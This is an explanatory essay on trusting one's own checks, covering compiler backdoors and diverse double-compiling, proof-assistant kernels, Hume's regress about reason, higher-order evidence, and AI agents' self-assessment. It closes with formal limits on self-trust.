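A version of Alston's problem arises in software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into machine code, which a computer runs. The compiler is itself a program that an earlier compiler translated. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed how an attacker could exploit this dependence on earlier compilers.

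1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. The attacker adds a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this altered source code and then deletes the changes from it.

The source code for the login program and the compiler is now clean. But compiling the clean compiler source with the altered compiler produces another altered compiler, so even careful reading of the source code will never reveal the tampering. Someone could examine the machine code instead, but the same compiler may also have altered the program they use to display it.

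Recompiling the compiler with itself also doesn't show whether it has been tampered with. A clean compiler and a tampered one can both reproduce themselves exactly, so a perfect match has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

David A. Wheeler proposed a better test in 2005, called diverse double-compiling. It uses a second compiler from a different origin.

1. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result is a new compiler that should behave as the source code describes, although its machine code will look different from the suspect's.
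2. The tester uses this new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. The tester compares the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, and compiling the same code always gives the same result, the two should be identical. Both come from the same source code, translated by compilers that follow the same instructions. If the suspect compiler contains hidden tampering, the two should differ, because the second compiler would not be expected to insert the same tampering. Wheeler later used the method on GCC, a widely used compiler, with an Intel compiler as the second one.

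The second compiler can contain errors, and even tampering, as long as the tampering wouldn't affect this test in the same way. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways, and testers can make this harder by repeating the test with a third. Harmless details such as a recorded date can also cause a mismatch, so a mismatch doesn't prove an attack.

A match shows that the machine code corresponds to the source code, but someone still has to read the source code to check it for malicious code. The tester also trusts the computer and the programs that run the test.

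Another approach is to shrink the part that people have to trust. In 2023 the developers of Guix, a system for building and managing software, announced that they could build its compilers from source code starting with a 357-byte program. A patient person can check a program that small by hand. The build still relies on an operating system and a processor that nobody can check by hand.

### Proof checkers and their kernels

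Mathematicians use a similar strategy for proofs too long or complicated to check by eye. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. It may contain hundreds of thousands of lines of code, which certainly include mistakes.

In the 1970s the computer scientist Robin Milner and his colleagues found a way to make most of those mistakes harmless. They allowed only a small part of the program, now called the kernel, to accept a statement as a theorem. The rest can search for proofs by any method, including unreliable ones, but the kernel must check each step. A mistake outside the kernel may stop someone from finding a proof, but it should not turn a false statement into a theorem. The kernel of one such program, HOL Light, has only a few hundred lines.

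Some proof assistants can also export a complete proof for other people's programs to recheck. Lean, a popular proof assistant, has independent checkers written in different programming languages. A false theorem would get through only if every checker accepted the same invalid step, so their agreement is evidence, as it was with Roxanne's gauge and dipstick. Their agreement does not protect against a fault in the rules of logic they all implement.

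If the system proved its own rules consistent, the proof would give no reason to trust them, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including "this system is consistent". Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency if it can express enough arithmetic and a machine can check its proofs.

In 2006 John Harrison, who created HOL Light, used it to prove its own logic consistent, but he first had to add a stronger axiom. Anyone who doubted the original axioms would have at least as much reason to doubt the stronger one. The work was still useful because it also checked a model of the kernel's code for mistakes.

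Users of these systems therefore trust the axioms, the kernels and the computers that run them. They also have to trust their own understanding of what a theorem states. In Lean's main mathematical library, for example, dividing any number by zero gives zero, a convention that simplifies many proofs. A reader who doesn't know that may misunderstand a theorem that every checker has correctly accepted.

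## Doubting one's own judgment

When a reader misunderstands a correctly checked theorem, the mistake is in the reader's reasoning. People use that reasoning to decide how much to trust every gauge, witness and memory, so doubting it could lead them to doubt everything they believe. In 1739 David Hume argued that it would, and that anyone who carried the doubt through consistently would have no beliefs left.

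### Hume's regress

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume starts with mathematics, where the rules are certain but the people who apply them make mistakes. When merchants trust a long sum, they rely on the accountant's skill and on cross-checks built into the accounts, as well as on the certainty of arithmetic. A long sum is a series of additions of two numbers, and if each of those were certain, the total would be too. Since the total is only probable, Hume concludes that even the smallest addition is only probable. His argument then continues in five steps.

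1. People make mistakes even in sums, so they should consider how often their reasoning has gone wrong before and adjust their confidence in the result.
2. Judgments that were only probable to begin with need the same correction.
3. The estimate of one's own reliability is also a judgment and may be wrong, so it needs correcting too.
4. Even if that further correction is favorable, it is only probable, so it must weaken the original belief a little more.
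5. The corrections never end, and nothing finite can survive endless reductions. The result is "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

Hume uses "extinction" to mean having no opinion. Millican (2018) explains in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason* that Hume measures the strength of evidence by subtracting failures from successes and dividing by the total. Someone who has been right 95 times out of 100 gets 0.9, and someone who has been right half the time gets 0. A score of 0 on this scale therefore corresponds to a credence of 1/2.

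Hume did not think anyone would reach that point. After one or two corrections the thinking becomes strained and stops affecting what people believe, and he took this as evidence that belief depends more on feeling than on reasoning. But he said he could find no error in the argument. The argument does not appear in his *Enquiry* of 1748, and Millican suggests that Hume had seen its flaw by then.

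### Which way a doubt points

The fourth step is doubtful. In Millican's example, someone has solved a quadratic equation and will lose $1,000 if the answer is wrong. They have solved 95% of such equations correctly in the past, so insurance against a mistake is worth $50 to them. Then they begin to doubt the 95%. If they recheck their records and get 97%, they should become more confident in the answer, and the insurance is worth only $30.

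Before they recheck, they don't know which way the figure will move. If they think their true reliability is equally likely to be 92% or 98%, their credence in the answer should be the average, which is still 95%. The doubt is a reason to look at the records again, but not to be less confident in the answer.

Someone who realizes that they may have made a mistake does not yet know whether it made them overconfident or underconfident. Roush, Allen and Herbert (2012) call this the Problem of Direction in *Skepticism about Reasoning*. In one of their examples, a person has credence 0.9 in a claim, is 80% sure of having reasoned well, and thinks the right credence would be 0.6 if they hadn't. Their new credence is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.84. Another person starts at 0.8, is 70% sure of having reasoned well, and thinks that any mistake was probably excessive caution, in which case the right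 credence would be 0.95. This person's credence rises to about 0.85.

Roush and her co-authors also use Hume's principle against him. Suppose every doubt should weaken the result of the reasoning it is about. The second judgment lowered confidence in the original belief, so a doubt about that judgment should restore some of that confidence.

Even if every correction did lower the belief, it would not have to reach zero. A credence of 0.9 that falls by 0.1, then by 0.01, then by 0.001 and so on never drops below 0.78. Hume's conclusion follows only if the reductions stay large enough to bring the credence to zero, and he gives no reason to think they would.

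### What does shrink to nothing

The probability that all the uncertain claims on a list are true does shrink as Hume describes. Roush and colleagues point out that it falls with each claim added, as it did for the twenty reports that were each 95% likely to be true. But adding claims does not make the first one any less probable.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg use the formula with which Reichenbach answered Lewis to show that each further level of doubt lowers credence by less. In their example, a mathematician named Maurice adds up the numbers from 1 to 1,000 and gets 500,500. If he is at least 75% reliable, his credence in the answer should be 0.9. If he is less reliable, it should be 0.5, since he may still have the right answer. If the same two figures apply at every higher level of doubt, his credence falls from 0.9 to 0.86 to 0.844 and levels off at 5/6, or about 0.83.

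The successive reductions are 0.04, 0.016 and 0.0064, each 0.4 times the one before. The effect of each further doubt on the first belief therefore shrinks towards zero, and Maurice's credence in that belief stays above 80%. With other figures, further doubts can raise the credence. If the two conditional credences are 0.8 and 0.3, and Maurice thinks he is as likely to be wrong as right at the highest level he considers, his credence is 0.55 with one level of doubt and approaches 0.6 as he adds more. Atkinson and Peijnenburg suggest that Hume did not distinguish between a belief growing weaker and further doubts having less effect on it.

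### Whether reason requires the next step

Maurice would have trouble finding the figures for the higher levels. He may have a record of his past sums, but probably not of his past estimates of his reliability at sums, and almost certainly not of his estimates of those estimates. Millican therefore denies that reason obliges anyone to continue.

The offer of insurance gives the person with the equation a practical reason to estimate their own reliability. They would have a reason to assess that estimate in turn only if they had new information about its accuracy. For example, if they had found that their many past estimates were always three points too high, they should lower 95% to 92%, which makes the insurance worth $80. But they should keep their answer to the equation, which is still more than ten times as likely to be right as wrong. Millican finds it hard to imagine a realistic case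 for adding a further level of assessment.

Ted Morris had defended Hume by arguing that it is dogmatic to stop checking one's judgment at any level unless judgments at that level are infallible. That demand seems too strong, because people can reasonably stop when they have nothing else to consult that might change their estimate, even though the estimate may be wrong. Millican adds that whether more self-examination improves a judgment is a question of fact. A chess player who worries about past failures in the endgame often plays the next one worse.

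This answers a doubt based only on the general fact that people make mistakes. But sometimes a person learns something specific about their reasoning on a particular occasion.

### A pilot in thin air

Philosophers call such information higher-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* illustrates it with Aisha, who is flying a small, unpressurized plane. She calculates from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, and her evidence supports this conclusion to degree 0.99.

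Then she notices her altitude. The air is thin enough to cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning but leaves people feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do this kind of calculation at this altitude get the right answer only half the time.

This resembles the case of the red lamp, but the lamp stops a red look from being good evidence that a bean is red, whereas thin air doesn't affect the connection between the gauge readings and the fuel. A colleague on the ground who hears the readings over the radio can be 99% confident that Aisha has enough fuel, even if he knows how high she is flying. Only Aisha has a reason to doubt the conclusion, so it makes sense for her to radio him.

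### Why conditioning has trouble with self-doubt

Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, argues that this difference creates a problem for conditioning. In his example, a scientist is confident on Sunday that if Monday's experiment gives a certain result, her hypothesis is true. She also considers the possibility that someone will slip a drug into her coffee on Monday morning. The drug impairs people's ability to judge explanations without their noticing. It would not change what the result shows about the hypothesis, so on Sunday her credence in the hypothesis, given both the result and the drug, is high.

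On Monday she gets the result and learns that she has been drugged. Conditioning requires her to adopt her conditional credence from Sunday and be confident in the hypothesis. Yet she should not trust her own judgment that the result supports it, even if she is immune to the drug.

Learning of an equipment fault causes no such conflict. If a power surge might spoil the instrument on Monday, then on Sunday her credence in the hypothesis given both the result and the surge is already low. Conditioning on both therefore gives the right answer.

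Christensen supposes that the drug also distorts people's memories of their earlier opinions, so the scientist cannot rely on her memory of how confident she was on Sunday.

Christensen first took the case to be a counterexample to conditioning but withdraws that claim in a footnote. Besides learning about the result and the drug, the scientist learns on Monday that it is now Monday, the day on which she is impaired. Conditioning may therefore not apply in its simple form. Christensen still sees a real contrast with the case of the power surge, because there the scientist also learns that it is Monday, and learning this makes no difference.

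The conflict is clearer in logic. If all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, then Ferdinand is not a bull. Suppose someone works this out and then learns that they have taken a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong. Betting heavily on their answer seems reckless. But the laws of probability require them to be fully confident in a conclusion that follows from premises they don't doubt, and no further evidence can change that. Christensen concludes that they have to "bracket" some of their reasons, or set them aside even though they are good. On this view, the best available response still falls short of an ideal, because the person does not believe something their evidence implies.

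### Three responses for the pilot

Suppose Aisha's credence that she had enough fuel was 0.7 before she read her gauges. The table compares the responses for two levels of impairment.

| Response | If pilots at this altitude are right 50% of the time | If they are right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the conclusion | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Match confidence to reliability | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Match confidence to reliability, allowing for the prior | 0.70 | 0.90 |
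| Return toward the prior, in proportion to the doubt | 0.70 | 0.87 |

The argument for keeping the conclusion is that altitude does not affect how much fuel is in the tank. If the readings logically implied that the pilot had enough, they would still imply it when combined with the warning. Some philosophers therefore think she should stay confident and also believe that her evidence supports her conclusion. But if the prior probability of having enough fuel is 0.7 and the pilots' reasoning is no better than chance, three in ten pilots who reached this conclusion would not have enough, and they would feel as sure as she does.

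Others who keep the conclusion distinguish whether it is true from whether the evidence supports it. They think Aisha should be confident that she has enough fuel, because the gauges support that, and should also believe that her evidence probably doesn't support it, because of the altitude. Philosophers call this combination epistemic akrasia. It takes all her evidence into account, but Sophie Horowitz objects that it permits bootstrapping. After many such flights, Aisha could count every conclusion she was confident of as correct and decide that thin air had never affected her.

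Epistemic akrasia is not always absurd. Suppose someone glances at a clock that has a minute hand and no markings, and the glance justifies a credence of 0.5 in the hand's true position and 0.25 in each position next to it. If the hand is at 20 minutes past, the viewer's credence in 20 should be 0.5. But they can work out that if the hand were at 19 or 21, the right credence in 20 would be only 0.25. They therefore expect the rational credence in 20 to be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.375. They are more confident than they expect it is rational to be, yet they have done nothing wrong. Aisha has no such excuse, because she has a specific reason to think that her calculation may be worthless.

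Aisha could instead match her confidence to her expected reliability. The simple version of this rule gives 0.5, but it ignores that she probably had enough fuel to begin with. If pilots are equally accurate whether or not they have enough fuel, a conclusion that is right only half the time is no evidence, so Bayes' theorem gives the prior probability, 0.7. The alarm example needed the same correction because fires are rare.

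Thomas Kelly also objects that setting the gauges aside makes rationality too easy. A pilot who bungled the calculation would end up with the same credence as Aisha, who did it perfectly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christensen answers that the pilot who made the mistake may have responded correctly to the warning while still being less rational overall.

Someone who follows the rule may also meet equally thoughtful people who reject it, and the rule then seems to require that person to become less confident in the rule itself. Adam Elga makes an exception for such principles. Christensen holds that people should keep following the rule even when they have reason to doubt it, which means accepting some akrasia.

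### Treating self-doubt like forgetting

*Bayesianism and self-doubt* (Bradley, 2020) proposes that Aisha should return to her earlier priors. Bradley treats a person who can't trust an inference from some evidence as if they had forgotten the evidence, at least as far as the conclusion is concerned. They still believe the evidence but infer nothing from it. In one example, a traveller can reach Shangri-La by road or by sea and arrives seeming to remember the road. The traveller should return to the credence they had before setting out, whether they can't trust the memory itself or any inference from it.

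In Bradley's version of the case, the scientist's credence in the hypothesis is 0.5 on Saturday. It rises to 0.9 on Sunday, when she learns the result, and returns to 0.5 on Monday, when she learns about the drug. She remains certain of the result. If she is only half sure that she can reason from it, her credence should be 0.7, halfway between 0.5 and 0.9. In the table, the 0.87 for Aisha comes from treating an 80% success rate as a 60% chance of reasoning normally and a 40% chance of guessing.

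When the doubt is complete, Bradley's method and the corrected reliability method both give Aisha 0.7. Their agreement is a good reason to prefer that figure to 0.5 or 0.99. The two methods differ slightly when the doubt is partial, because Bayes' theorem also takes into account which answer she reached.

Bradley considers several difficulties with the method:

- People who doubt their own reasoning still have to work out what their prior was, perhaps without trusting their memory of it. Bradley replies that they doubt only one inference, and that they can average over the priors they think they may have had.
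- Someone may have both a short proof and a long proof of the same conclusion. Doubting the long one should not reduce their confidence, although forgetting the premises would. Bradley limits the simple rule to conclusions reached by a single route.
- If the inference is purely mathematical, returning to the prior means giving a necessary truth a credence below 1. Bradley accepts that even an ideal agent would then break the laws of probability.

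The method also doesn't cover people who learn that they may have been impaired all along, because they have no earlier trusted state to return to. Bradley thinks ordinary conditioning can handle that case.

Miriam Schoenfield offers a different explanation of why both high and reduced confidence can seem right for Aisha. The best plan to follow perfectly may not be the best plan to make. Someone who has to leave home at 10:30 but always runs late should plan to leave at 10. Similarly, "believe what the gauges support" would be the best plan for a pilot who was sure to carry it out, while "be less confident at high altitude" is better for one who might fail. Horowitz objects that by this standard "have a sandwich before reasoning" could also count as a rule of rational belief. That is a fair objection to using the standard to define rationality, but not to the advice about altitude, since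 a pilot deciding what to do there has to allow for the chance that she will reason badly.

### AI agents that reject their own conclusions

Reducing her confidence is the better policy for Aisha because she cannot tell by introspection whether her reasoning is sound. Hypoxic pilots also feel clear-headed, so feeling clear-headed has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues more generally that people can't normally be disposed to keep a belief only when a warning about it is misleading, because they would have to respond to errors they hadn't noticed.

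Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, argues that some AI agents could keep a conclusion that their own self-assessment rejects. In Agolli's example, an agent examines a software library and correctly concludes that attackers could exploit one of the library's functions. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong, but doesn't point to any mistake. The part of the agent that assesses its own reasoning accepts the warning, yet the agent keeps its conclusion. A designer could prevent such conflicts with a veto, a rule that withdraws every conclusion the self-assessment rejects.

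Agolli then considers 1,000 conclusions that have drawn such warnings, of which 100 rest on sound reasoning and 900 do not. An internal signal, such as a level of confidence not available to the self-assessment, marks 95 of the sound conclusions and 45 of the unsound ones. Keeping a sound conclusion gains a point, keeping an unsound one loses a point, and dropping one of either kind scores zero. The last column shows the results if keeping an unsound conclusion loses three points instead.

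| Policy | Sound conclusions kept | Unsound conclusions kept | Score | Score if errors cost 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defer to the self-assessment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep only marked conclusions | 95 | 45 | +50 | −40 |
| Keep everything | 100 | 900 | −800 | −2,600 |

Nine out of ten warnings are right, so without the signal the agent would do best to defer. The signal lets the agent pick out 140 conclusions, 68% of which are sound. It is 19 times as common among sound conclusions as among unsound ones, which outweighs the starting odds of 9 to 1 against a conclusion being sound.

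The ranking depends on the scoring. Keeping the marked conclusions beats deferring only if the penalty for an unsound conclusion is less than 95/45, or about 2.1, times the reward for a sound one. Agolli's scoring also gives no penalty for dropping a sound conclusion, which in this example could mean ignoring a real security hole. If the penalty is one point for dropping a sound conclusion and three for keeping an unsound one, keeping the marked conclusions is again better, scoring −45 compared with −100 for deferring.

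Letting a self-assessment veto an agent's conclusions may make the results worse, even if the self-assessment is very accurate. In a more detailed version of the example, the self-assessment has its own cue, such as the result of a rough check. It approves 60 of the 1,000 conclusions, and 920 of its 1,000 judgments are correct. A veto affects only the conclusions that the agent would otherwise keep and the self-assessment rejects. Of these 101 conclusions, 57 are sound. The agent keeps only marked conclusions, so in many of the disagreements the signal reflects something that the self-assessment missed. Adding the veto would lower the score from 50 to 37.

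The self-assessment is still useful for deciding what to check. Among the conclusions the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 that the self-assessment rejects are unsound, as is one of the 39 it approves. Suppose that reports score like the conclusions themselves, and that the agent can give up 0.2 points to have a report checked and withdraw it if it is unsound. Checking the reports of the 101 rejected conclusions would raise their total from 13 to 36.8 points, while checking the other 39 would lower theirs from 37 to 30.2.

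When an agent's conclusion conflicts with its self-assessment, the conflict alone doesn't show which is wrong. In Agolli's contrasting case, an auditing agent sees two entries with the same identifier and concludes that someone paid an invoice twice, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. In its self-assessment, the agent correctly rejects this conclusion, and here it should defer to the self-assessment. Training an agent to make its conclusions and self-assessments agree could therefore make either of them worse.

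The best fix in the library example is to give the self-assessment access to the signal, or to the agent's record of keeping sound conclusions. The self-assessment would then reflect that 56% of the disputed conclusions are sound, and the conflict would disappear. So the example supports using all the available information more than it supports accepting the conflict. Someone also has to test the signal against known results in cases that have drawn warnings. An agent that judged the signal by its own conclusions would repeat Roxanne's mistake with the fuel gauge.

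Agolli does not claim that any existing system works this way. In one study Agolli cites, Orgad and colleagues trained a classifier on a language model's internal states to detect wrong answers. On one set of questions, the classifier scored 0.85, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.74 for asking the model about its own answers. This suggests that models contain information about their errors that doesn't appear in their self-assessments. But the study measured whether answers were correct, not whether the reasoning was sound, and a model may contain such information without it affecting which conclusions the model keeps.

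### Formal limits on self-trust

Mathematical logic limits how far a reasoner can prove its own reliability. Gödel proved that no consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, a limit that also applies to proof assistants. Martin Löb extended this result in 1955 by showing that such a theory can prove "if this theory proves S, then S is true" only for statements S that it already proves. A machine that accepted only what it could prove in such a theory therefore could not prove in general that its future theorems will be true.

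Graded confidence allows more than binary trust does. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described an algorithm called a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. By definition, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and limited losses could make unlimited profits by buying and selling bets at those probabilities. This condition resembles the betting arguments for the laws of probability.

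A logical inductor becomes almost certain that no proof up to a given length leads to a contradiction, even if that length grows very quickly as the inductor runs. But the probability it assigns to there being no such proof of any length stays below 1.

It also comes to trust its own future probabilities, which is an approximate version of the reflection principle. In the long run, its present probability for a statement, given that its later probability will be at least 0.8, is at least about 0.8. This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because the theorem concerns proof, whereas this trust is probabilistic and improves with time.

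The trust applies to the probabilities the algorithm produces as mathematically defined. One logical inductor does not have to trust another that has run for longer, at least on statements that nobody can prove or refute. Nor does the trust extend to the output of a computer running the algorithm, since a cosmic ray might flip a bit in its memory. How often a particular machine runs the algorithm correctly is an empirical question, like how often a thermometer breaks. A machine that detected its memory chips were failing would be in much the same position as Aisha, and would also do well to have another machine repeat the calculation.
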